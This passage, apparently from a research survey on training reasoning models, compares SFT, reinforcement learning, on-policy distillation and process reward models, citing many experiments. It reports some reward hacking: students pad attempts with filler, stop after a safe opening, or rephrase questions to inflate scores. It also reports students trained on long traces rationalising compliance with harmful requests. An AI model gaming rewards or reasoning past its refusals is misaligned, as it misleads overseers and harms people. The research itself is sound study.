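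*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* also compares SFT with reinforcement learning on the same problems. SFT did much better at reasoning, scoring 66.0% on AIME 2024, while reinforcement learning scored at most 19.7%. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% with it from the same base model.

### What did not recover

Recovery depended on the student model. Qwen3-1.7B-Base finished training slightly below its starting level in mathematics, programming and science, but improved on MMLU-Pro. Its science answers still averaged about 28,000 tokens by then. In one example, it checked the same three numbers dozens of times without reaching a conclusion. Small students in Li, Yue and colleagues' experiments also struggled with long traces.

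It also depended on who wrote the solutions. The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base on short human-written solutions to the same problems, and separately on the short write-ups that Qwen3-32B gave after its reasoning:

| Test | Before | Human solutions | Model's write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8% | 74.8% | 82.4% |
| Programming | 37.5% | 20.4% | 40.3% |
| Following instructions | 64.2% | 52.8% | 71.7% |

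After eight epochs, the model trained on the human solutions still did worse on all three tests than it had before training. The team attributes this to the quality of the solutions, some of which skip steps. The write-ups may also have been easier to learn from because a related model wrote them. But InternLM2.5-20B, which is from a different family, also got worse at mathematics when trained on the human solutions and better when trained on the write-ups. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for an explanation in the training data, and filters the examples to try to close the gap between RL and SFT in models that read images.

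The ability to follow instructions did not always recover, even with good long traces. InternLM2.5-20B's score fell from 51.1% to 46.9%, and Granite-4.1-8B's fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, InternLM's score returned to 51.1%.

The clearest lasting loss was in safety. The team gave Qwen3-14B-Base 300 harmful requests before and after training, and another model judged the answers. It rated 20.0% of them fully harmful before training, 53.7% after training on long traces, and 23.3% after training on the write-ups alone. Greater fluency is unlikely to explain the difference, because the student trained on write-ups scored higher on ordinary requests. Students trained on long traces often reasoned their way to complying, for instance by writing that the answer was "for educational purposes". By the team's automatic count, this kind of reasoning appeared in 6.3% of answers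 before training and 67.3% after, even though the training data contained only mathematics. The team suggests that the student had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and applied this to its own tendency to refuse.

### Is distance from the starting model a cause?

Shenfeld and colleagues' digit task provides the best evidence that distance from the original policy is itself harmful. The task is so simple that they could work out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least change to that policy. A network trained by SFT on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, as we would expect if distance causes forgetting. But new labels also change other things about training, such as how strongly each example changes the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts older abilities.

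The evidence from language models is less convincing. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with two small students, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. This figure combines tasks with very different typical divergences, which could hide a closer relationship within each task, but comparisons within a task also give little support for one. The team trained each student on three tasks, once with its own earlier answers and once with the larger model's. In four of the six student-task pairs, the version that diverged more from the starting model forgot less. Some of these differences were small, and the divergence estimates used only 100 examples. Reinforcement learning had by far the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every case, so divergence does distinguish it from SFT.

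How far a model's internal representations move during training does not reliably predict how well it performs outside the training task. Huan and colleagues measured this shift on tasks that need little reasoning. The copy of the model that imitated long reasoning traces shifted by 38.2 and averaged 21.1% accuracy on these tasks, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning shifted by 36.9 and averaged 53.2%. A third copy, trained on short solutions, shifted by 113.7 and averaged 29.0%.

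For language models, then, distance looks more like a useful marker than an established cause. Measuring the KL divergence from the starting model while longer training restores the lost scores would help test this. If the divergence keeps growing as the scores recover, distance can't be what lowered them. If it shrinks again, as answer length did, distance could still be the cause.

The two sides also measure different things. Chen and colleagues started with models that already followed instructions and measured which abilities they kept, as Shenfeld and colleagues did with their language model. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* starts with base models, which have less instruction training to lose, and measures what they gain. An overall score can't separate losses from gains. A student whose science score rises from 42% to 63% may have kept every correct answer and added 21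 points, or lost 10 points on questions it used to get right and gained 31 on others. Counting the questions it answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards would show which happened.

Running the long training on instruction-tuned models would also help. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* cites a similar study in which a small amount of long-trace data lowered such models' accuracy in mathematics and more data restored it, but it didn't cover other subjects. Self-distillation from demonstrations could provide another test. In this method, a copy of the student sees an example and acts as the teacher, so the student can learn similar content from a policy much closer to its own.

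## Experiments and laboratory reports on correcting the student's own attempts

A student that trains on its own text tends to keep its other abilities, but a grade on the final answer doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. On-policy distillation supplies that information by having a teacher score every token of the trace the student writes.

### How on-policy distillation works

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, adapted the idea behind DAgger to language models. An earlier method, ImitKD, had mixed student-written text with a fixed dataset, and they went on to train on the student's text alone. In the version that Thinking Machines uses, each round of training has four steps:

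1. The student attempts a problem.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token the student wrote there. It writes nothing itself.
3. Each token gets the score log π_T − log π_S, where π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it after the same preceding text.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable.

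At each position, the average score over all the tokens the student might have written is the negative of the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher. Raising the scores therefore reduces this divergence.

Suppose the student applies the bad shortcut to 97 × 102. With invented probabilities, and treating each piece as one token, the scores might look like this:

| The student writes | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
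|---|---|---|---|
| 100² | 60% | 20% | −1.1 |
| − 3 × 2 | 70% | 0.1% | −6.6 |
| = 10,000 − 6 | 99% | 97% | −0.02 |
| = 9,994 | 99% | 98% | −0.01 |

Most of the penalty falls on "− 3 × 2", where the solution goes wrong. Starting with 100² is unusual but can lead to a correct solution. The wrong answer, 9,994, receives almost no penalty because it equals 10,000 − 6. Reinforcement learning would have given the whole attempt a zero.

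Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a real attempt. A 4-billion-parameter student had to work out how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The answer is none, because they melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family, gave its largest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading phrases and did not penalize the wrong final answer.

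The score depends only on what the teacher would write next, so the student receives no penalty for a mistake that the teacher would also make or go along with.

Agarwal and colleagues' basic version also trains on student-written text, but it compares the full distributions over next tokens and uses forward KL. They tested several measures, and the best one depended on the task. On grade-school math problems, the teacher scored 27.9% and one student, with 250 million parameters, started at 10.2%. Students learned more from their own attempts alone than from a fixed set of solutions or a mixture of the two. Averaged over three student sizes, the gain in arithmetic was 1.9 times that of the older distillation methods. All the students had supervised fine-tuning first, because the method needs attempts good enough for a teacher to give feedback on.

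### What laboratories report

Plain imitation, meaning ordinary SFT on another model's text, set a high standard, with some of the best results for small models in this literature. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained smaller models on about 800,000 traces from its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to Thinking Machines, the students based on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B reached 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024. A later student, made from Qwen3-8B with traces from an updated R1, reached 86%.

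The developers of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, compared two ways to continue from that point. Both runs started from a student that had already imitated a teacher's traces. Thinking Machines reproduces their figures:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
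| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute. It took 1,800 hours, which presumably excludes the time spent training the teacher. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher, so the comparison is most useful to a developer that already has a strong model and wants a small one.

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment, starting from the Qwen3-8B-Base student that SFT had brought to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. The company estimated what it would have cost to get there with more SFT. These are the amounts of computation, in units of 10²⁰ operations:

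| Stage | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| First SFT, to 60% | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| More SFT, to about 70% (estimated) | 34 | 15 |
| On-policy distillation, to 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

On-policy distillation takes about one-ninth of the compute of more SFT if the teacher's traces already exist, and about one-thirtieth if they still have to be generated. These estimates assume that SFT would have continued to improve performance at the same rate up to 2 million prompts. The table also shows that the student used more compute in the first round of imitation than both models together used in the on-policy stage. On-policy distillation was an efficient way to finish the training, but these results don't show that it could have replaced the first stage.

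The conditions were also favorable, because the student could in principle reproduce its teacher exactly. The company calculated compute as if the teacher had 32 billion parameters, but it actually used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better and is a further-trained version of the student's base model.

Other developers have adopted the method. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) says that the developers of GLM-5 and Xiaomi's MiMo, like those of Qwen3, report substantial gains. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also cites the technical reports of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3. Developers have less reason to publish failed runs, so most of the evidence about failures comes from academic groups working with small models.

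### When the strongest teacher is the worst

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately with four teachers: the standard Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a version of each with extra reinforcement learning. The strongest teacher was the 4-billion-parameter model with the extra training, but its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. The best student came from the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the extra training. Training on the student's own text therefore did not prevent the strongest teacher from producing a worse student than a weaker teacher did.

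To explain the result, Wang and colleagues define a teacher's informativeness as

I = (average score of correct attempts) − (average score of wrong attempts),

where the score of an attempt is the mean of its token scores. If correct attempts average −0.2 and wrong ones −0.3, I is 0.1, and training favors the correct attempts. If the figures are the other way round, training pushes the student toward its own mistakes.

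The measure *I* was negative throughout training for the strongest teacher. It was close to zero for the two standard models, whose students improved quickly on easier problems but soon stopped improving on AIME 2025. For the best teacher, it started negative and became positive during training. So the measure fits the results, but a developer who checked it only at the start would have rejected the best teacher.

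Informativeness can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter teacher that failed to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter student at all. Given one correct and one wrong attempt by the student, this teacher scored the correct one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for a teacher that did improve the student. They suggest that the failed teacher's scores on different tokens pulled the student in different directions and partly canceled out, but they haven't tested this.

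They propose two conditions for success: the teacher must reason in a way similar to the student's, and it must be able to do something that the student's earlier training didn't already cover. Their evidence comes mainly from DeepSeek's distilled models (called R1-Distill here) and versions of them that other groups trained further with reinforcement learning:

| Student | Teacher | What the teacher is | Result |
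|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | A larger model with the same training | Little or no gain |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | The larger model after reinforcement learning | Much larger gain |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | The student itself after reinforcement learning | Closes over 80% of the gap to the teacher |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | The student itself before reinforcement learning | Falls back to its earlier level |
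| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | A larger, slightly stronger model | Falls back to the same level |

In the last row, the student ended up worse than it started, even though its teacher scores higher than it does. On-policy distillation rewards the student for resembling the teacher, even when this lowers the student's accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter teacher apparently reasons much as the small model did before reinforcement learning, but makes fewer mistakes. The student went back to reasoning that way and lost what reinforcement learning had taught it, without becoming as reliable as the larger model.

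The condition about similar reasoning rests on a comparison of two 4-billion-parameter teachers with roughly equal scores, again with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. One was the standard Qwen3-4B, and the other was the 4-billion-parameter base model trained directly with reinforcement learning. The second produced the better student, and its most probable tokens overlapped more with the student's at the start. Wang and colleagues' worst teacher was also a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, but it apparently started from the standard Qwen3-4B, so it had probably moved further from the base student.

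Li and colleagues also tested which tokens matter most for training. They listed the 16 most probable next tokens for the student and for the teacher, and trained only on the tokens in both lists. This worked almost as well as training on the student's full list, while training on the tokens in only one list worked much less well. In successful runs, the shared tokens carried 97–99% of the probability throughout, and the overlap between the lists rose from about 72% to over 91%. On-policy distillation therefore mostly adjusts the student's preferences among tokens it already considers likely. If a step needs an idea that the student would almost never write, the teacher's feedback can rarely reinforce it.

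Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by measuring the share of problems a student solves at least once in many attempts. The distilled students did better than the untrained model with up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts rose toward 1,024. Part of the narrowing could be luck, since 1,024 random guesses at an AIME problem would include the right answer 64% of the time.

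### Long attempts and padded ones

The teacher's advice also gets worse as the student's text gets longer. Li and colleagues took student attempts of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points, and let the teacher continue. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's continuations were right 37 percentage points more often than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the difference was 2 points. The student was probably stuck in many of these long attempts, so the decline may be gentler in ordinary ones. But DAgger's guarantee is weak in this situation, because the teacher can't recover from the student's mistakes.

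Training runs showed the same problem. The student did better with attempts limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens than with limits of 500 or 1,000, which give it too little to learn from. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable. In the 15,000-token run, the student's choices became erratic first at the ends of its attempts, then earlier and earlier.

A student can also improve its scores without reasoning better. Wang and colleagues found this in the common version of reverse KL that averages the scores over an attempt, although Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's behavior. Suppose a wrong solution of 1,000 tokens has a total score of −100, or −0.1 per token. If the student adds 9,000 tokens of filler that the teacher scores at about 0, the average rises to −0.01. In one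 of their runs, attempts grew until they reached the length limit, and the average score improved while accuracy collapsed. In another, the student learned to write a safe opening such as "We are given the problem" and then stop.

Adding up the scores would remove the reward for padding, since neutral tokens don't change a sum. Wang and colleagues instead limited how large any single token's score could be. This stopped both kinds of failure in their experiments and gave better results on seven benchmarks than ordinary on-policy distillation.

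### Fresh attempts and stored ones

If long, drifting attempts are the problem, it may be better to reuse stored attempts than to have the student keep writing new ones. Zhao, Fu and colleagues tested this at NVIDIA with a variant of on-policy distillation that collects one attempt per problem from the untrained student, has the teacher score each attempt once, and reuses them throughout training. Only the student's probabilities are updated as it learns. They compared this variant with ordinary on-policy distillation for 17 pairs of student and teacher, with models of 1.5 to 235 billion parameters. Averaged over training, stored attempts did better in 14 of the pairs.

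They also measured how many of the 64 most probable next tokens each student initially shared with its teacher. The lower this overlap, the more the student tended to gain from stored attempts (a correlation of −0.73). Three of the pairs show the range. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions, in percent:

| Student and teacher | Overlap | Untrained | Fresh attempts | Stored attempts | Teacher |
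|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, taught by a 4B model | 62.5% | 9.0 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, taught by a 30B model | 62.5% | 18.3 | 44.9 | 57.4 | 62.1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 (30B), taught by a version specialized in mathematics | 89.3% | 67.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

The table exaggerates the advantage in the first two rows, because the fresh attempts could run to 16,000 tokens and the stored ones only to 4,000. When both were limited to 4,000, stored attempts were 9.5 and 4.2 points ahead. The third pair comes from NVIDIA's own development of the model, where the teacher and student were already very similar and both methods closed almost the whole gap.

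A student that differs a lot from its teacher seems to get worse in a cycle. Its new attempts become longer and less like what the teacher would write, which makes the teacher's scores less useful, and the next attempts are worse. Zhao, Fu and colleagues found that stored attempts contained more tokens that the teacher considered more probable than the student did than fresh ones did. When they switched a student that had done well on stored attempts to fresh ones, its accuracy fell to the level it would have reached by using fresh attempts from the start. The same switch helped when the student and teacher had high overlap.

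The attempts still need to be the student's. With the same loss, training on stored traces from the teacher gave worse results than training on stored traces from the student. The student's attempts also need to be reasonably good. A base model's first attempts were too weak, and training it on fresh attempts worked better.

Studies disagree about whether a student should imitate the teacher before on-policy training, possibly because they started with different kinds of students. Li and colleagues found that SFT on 200,000 of the teacher's traces made the on-policy stage much more effective for a base model. Zhao, Fu and colleagues found that the same kind of preparation lowered the final score of students that already followed instructions.

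Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, compared plain imitation with both kinds of on-policy training, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher:

| Training | AIME 2024, 1.7B student | AIME 2024, 4B student | Programming, 1.7B student | Programming, 4B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SFT) | 6.5% | 57.1% | 4.3% | 34.7% |
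| Fresh attempts | 17.5% | 65.4% | 7.5% | 44.2% |
| Stored attempts | 19.8% | 66.4% | 5.8% | 42.7% |
| Stored attempts, weighted | 21.4% | 69.1% | 6.3% | 44.5% |

Stored and fresh attempts worked about equally well, and both did better than imitation alone. The last row uses the paper's own method, which handles problems that the teacher got wrong. A teacher can fail a problem and still give useful advice on parts of the student's attempt. Ai and colleagues therefore first train a copy of the student only on the problems the teacher solved. If this training makes the copy more likely to produce the student's attempt at one of the other problems, they give that attempt more weight.

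### A student that teaches itself from an expert's solution

The ideal teacher would know more than the student but reason in the same way. A copy of the student with a worked solution in its prompt comes close. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses such a copy as the teacher in on-policy distillation. The student attempts the problem without help. The copy reads the problem, the solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, then gives its token probabilities for the student's attempt. The student doesn't imitate the solution's wording, and the method needs no separate teacher model.

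The copy has the same parameters as the student, so its predictions should differ from the student's mostly where the solution makes a difference. If the student begins 97 × 102 with "100² − 3 × 2", a copy with a full expansion in its context will assign a higher probability to the missing middle terms, in words that the student might have used.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, measured how close such a copy stays to the original model. On tasks that required choosing the right call to a software tool, their model got 42% right by itself and 100% with a demonstration in view, and the reasoning was valid in all 50 traces they read. The copy's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, about half the 1.26 nats for a model trained on the demonstrations by SFT.

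In Zhao, Xie and colleagues' experiments, the solutions were traces by a stronger model. These are average scores on three mathematics competitions, in percent:

| Model | Before | SFT on the solutions | Reinforcement learning (best) | Self-distillation, 100 steps | Self-distillation (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
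| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |

Imitating the solutions left models of every size worse than before training, while self-distillation on the same solutions did not. Self-distillation also used less compute than reinforcement learning, with one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem instead of eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. But its gains were small for the two larger models. The columns marked "best" report the highest test score during training, which overstates the gains, and after 100 steps Qwen3-4B was only 0.2 points above where it started.

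Shenfeld and colleagues report larger gains on other kinds of tasks. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical questions whose answers came without reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its responses much shorter. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept responses almost as long as before. In another test, they taught a model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed aid, the model scored 80% after SFT on questions and answers, and 98% after self-distillation.

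A model that learned three skills in sequence through self-distillation also lost little of the earlier ones, whereas SFT on each new skill weakened the previous one. Both the informed teacher and the on-policy text contributed to these results. A student trained on traces written by that teacher did better than with ordinary SFT but worse than with self-distillation.

A model has to understand a demonstration to learn from it through self-distillation. On science questions, the method was worse than SFT for a model with 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it hard to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length, a change that is harder to make with a method that keeps the student close to its existing habits.

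### When seeing the solution does harm

The copy's style differs slightly from the student's because the copy has the answer. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, some students began their answers with phrases like "Based on the text", although they had been given no text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each attempt during training fixed this.

Losing expressions of doubt is a more serious problem. Kim and colleagues had shown that a student gets much worse when it imitates traces written with a full solution in view. They found the same with on-policy training, using SDPO, a close relative of Zhao, Xie and colleagues' method. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained on its own attempts while a copy that saw full solutions scored them. Its performance fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on an easier competition. The drop was smaller when the copy saw only the final write-up of each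 solution, but the student still got worse. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode also got worse. Training on their own attempts did not protect these students from a teacher that had no reason to be unsure.

Updating the teacher along with the student made things worse. Each round made the student more confident, which in turn made the teacher more confident. Keeping the teacher fixed at the original model, as Zhao, Xie and colleagues also do, reduced the damage.

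The variety of the training problems also mattered. With 128 problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on those problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it began to fall behind reinforcement learning even in training. On unseen competition problems, the student did worst after training on the smaller sets, and even the full set of about 14,000 problems left it below its starting level. This helps explain why SDPO did so well on the repetitive chemistry questions and in programming, where it was tested on the same 131 problems it was trained on.

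Zhao, Xie and colleagues may have avoided the damage by limiting how much any one token could contribute to the loss. They introduced the limit because the informed copy's predictions differed from the student's more on stylistic words than on the mathematics. In a test on the smallest model, performance collapsed without it. The limit probably protects words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student's attempts were also short, so training directly affected only the first part of the reasoning.

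Later work supports a cautious view. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports modest gains that appear only with certain models and settings, and that depend on the length of the attempts, the duration of training and what information the teacher is given. Robert and Qader warn that such detailed feedback can make a model's answers less varied. Shenfeld and colleagues did not find this in their tests, where the trained models still outperformed the original even when each had 128 attempts.

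In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) found that responses grew longer, rather than shorter, as performance fell under self-distillation. They added a second training signal that teaches the student to attend to the same earlier parts of its text as the informed copy. This prevented the growth in length and raised average accuracy by 5 to 8 points over ordinary self-distillation. These student models apparently needed help choosing what to look back at, whereas Kim and colleagues' needed to express more doubt, so a single correction for response length would not suit both.

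## Grading the steps instead of supplying them

On-policy distillation lowers a student's score when it writes something the teacher probably wouldn't have written, even if the step is correct. Process supervision can be more tolerant. A person or a model judges each step of the student's own trace, so the student never has to reproduce the expert's steps. Suppose the student is working out 97 × 102. The grader can approve the line "10,000 + 200 − 300 − 6" even though an expert would have skipped it, and can mark the line "10,000 − 3 × 2" as a mistake without supplying the correct one.

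Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers usually collect their judgments once and use them to train a process reward model, which then scores steps automatically. Developers can use the scores to pick the best of many finished solutions, to drop bad partial ones during a search, or as rewards in reinforcement learning.

The grader has to follow reasoning that it wouldn't have chosen, which can be hard even for experts. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked annotators with doctoral-level skill in mathematics to find the first mistake in solutions written by language models. The annotators didn't have to solve the problems, but they hesitated when they weren't sure how to, which made them slower and less accurate. The team then gave them reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of the model-written solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed,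 even when up to five checked the same solution. Among the solutions the team kept, the first three annotators agreed less than half the time on flawed solutions to the hardest problems.

### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on answers with feedback on steps, using grade-school problems from GSM8K and a model with 70 billion parameters. One version trained on its own successful attempts, in the same kind of loop as STaR. Another imitated human solutions. Each then wrote 96 attempts per problem, and either a majority vote or a trained scorer chose among them:

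| Training | Choice among attempts | Wrong answer | Wrong step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own successes | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own successes | Scorer trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two rows are the source of the well-known finding that the two kinds of feedback lead to similar answers but different reasoning. But the "process" side of that comparison is imitation, so the result shows that imitating human-written solutions worked for a base model on easy problems. Only the last two rows isolate the effect of grading steps, and there the differences are under one point. The error rates in the last column are also noisy. The last figure could range from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending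 on whether one rater or both had to report a mistake.

The step grader started as a copy of the scorer trained on answers, and people had labeled only 1,560 solutions for it. Surprisingly, the answer-trained scorer's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the correctness of the answers it had trained on. In simple arithmetic a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so learning to predict whether an answer is correct may amount to learning to spot mistakes. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset.

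OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) collected about 800,000 human judgments on steps in 75,000 solutions, all written by one model. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. To use the labelers' time well, the team mainly showed them solutions with wrong answers that the current grader had scored highly.

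The trained grader estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplies these probabilities to score a whole solution. Ten steps at 99% give a score of 90%, but if one of them drops to 20%, the score falls to 18%. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 72.4% using a grader trained on final answers and 69.6% using majority voting. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the three methods solved 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, respectively.

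The two scorers had trained on different solutions, so the team ran a second comparison on identical data, using the large step grader to label solutions for training much smaller graders. Its labels for each step worked better than its labels for whole solutions or a check of the final answer, however much data the small graders had. Its whole-solution labels also worked better than the answer check, which accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

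Solutions that reach the right answer despite a mistake become more common as problems get harder, which may be why step labels helped more in OpenAI's experiment than in the earlier one. Zheng and colleagues found a mistake in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. But Lightman and colleagues used their grader only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so their results don't show that step feedback produces a better student.

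### Labels from finished attempts

Math-Shepherd, a method that Peiyi Wang and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the human labelers:

1. Take a partial solution that ends with the step in question.
2. Have a model finish it several times.
3. Count how many of the completions reach the correct final answer.
4. Use the share of successes as the step's label, or count the step as correct if there was at least one.

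This requires only problems with known answers. However, the label measures how likely the model is to succeed from that step, not whether the step is correct. For example, the bad shortcut works for 98 × 102, so every completion that applies it succeeds and the step gets a perfect label. A correct step toward a difficult proof may get a zero because the model can't finish it.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained graders with labels from three sources. They then tested how well each grader located first mistakes in ProcessBench, and how often it chose a right answer from eight solutions:

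| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding mistakes (F1) | Choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Completions (the team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A 72-billion-parameter model's judgments | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labels from OpenAI | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The second and third rows use the same solutions, so the difference between them comes from the labels. The human labels are for other solutions, so comparisons with them are less direct. Still, the human labels produced the model that was best at finding mistakes, and did so with the least data.

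Human labels did not produce the grader that was best at choosing solutions, and majority voting, at 66.2%, did better than all four graders. This test counts any solution with a right answer as a success, so a grader gains nothing by rejecting one that got there through a mistake. Among ProcessBench solutions that reached the right answer through a mistake, the grader trained on human labels located the mistake 38% of the time, and one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels did so 4% of the time.

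Some graders seem to have learned to judge mainly the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the public graders they tested gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar test on solutions where a program had checked the final answer and human raters had separately checked the steps. The scores that two graders gave the steps still depended mostly on the answer.

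Combining two sources of labels helped. The Qwen team kept only solutions where the completions and the judging model agreed on where the first mistake was. This removed about 60% of the data, but the grader trained on the rest did about as well as the one trained on all the judging model's labels. The team's final graders, built this way, scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench.

### A stronger model can be a worse judge of progress

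If completions supply the labels, someone has to decide which model writes them. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, call this model the prover, and define the value of a step as the progress it makes:

progress = (prover's chance of success after the step) − (prover's chance before it)

Suppose a student makes a bad step. A very strong prover works around it, so its chance of success falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. For a prover closer to the student's level, the chance falls from 0.50 to 0.10. The step's progress is therefore −0.01 under the strong prover and −0.40 under the weaker one.

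The smaller drop is also much harder to measure. Distinguishing 0.99 from 0.98 with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) takes about 1,200 completions from before the step and as many from after it. Distinguishing 0.50 from 0.10 takes about nine of each. With eight completions, a typical number, the strong prover would usually succeed every time, so the step would look harmless.

A very weak prover is no use either, because it fails whichever step it starts from. Setlur and colleagues showed both effects by building provers of different strengths from one model. Their prover makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right, so its success rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the success rate of a single attempt. A step that lowers p from 50% to 10% lowers the prover's success rate by 40 points with K = 1, 59 points with K = 4 and 3 points with K = 32. In a search with a 2-billion-parameter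 Gemma model, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

They then used the Gemma models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B), as provers for each other. The 27B model gained more from the 9B prover than from a 27B one. In reinforcement learning, they tried the 2B and 9B models as provers. The 2B prover worked better for both 2B and 9B students, although the students overtook it early in training. Step rewards from these provers raised accuracy by more than 7% over rewards from a scorer trained on final answers, and needed about a sixth as many training samples.

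The smaller model wasn't better at math. According to the paper's theory, a prover needs to distinguish the student's good steps from its bad ones without differing too much from the student on which are which. Using the student as its own prover doesn't help, because ordinary reinforcement learning already credits each step, on average, with the change in the student's chance of success.

Measuring the change also prevents a problem that arises if one rewards the chance of success itself. Restating the question leaves a strong prover's chance at 0.99, so a student could collect 0.99 for every restatement. Setlur and colleagues observed something close to this: students rewarded with a strong prover's chances of success learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. The progress of a restatement is zero. If one adds up the progress over a whole trace, all the intermediate chances cancel,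 leaving

1 or 0 for the final answer − the prover's chance at the start.

So padding cannot raise the total. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that progress under any prover can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best, whereas rewarding the chance of success can favor a worse policy. The choice of prover still affects how quickly the student learns the best policy.

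Setlur and colleagues argue that a student may need trivial or even incorrect steps to reach a solution, and they want to reward steps for progress toward a right answer, whether or not the steps are correct. This is reasonable for training a problem solver, but a reader can't rely on those rewards to tell whether a particular step is true.

### Can final answers replace step labels?

In principle, feedback on whole traces contains a lot of information about steps. If an attempt with steps A and B scores 1 and another with steps A and C scores 0, then B must be worth 1 more than C, assuming that the total is the sum of the steps' values. Jia and colleagues generalize this by choosing the step values whose sums best match the observed totals. With n traces of H steps and M candidate sets of values, the resulting estimate of any policy's total reward is off by at most the order of

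H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ)/n)

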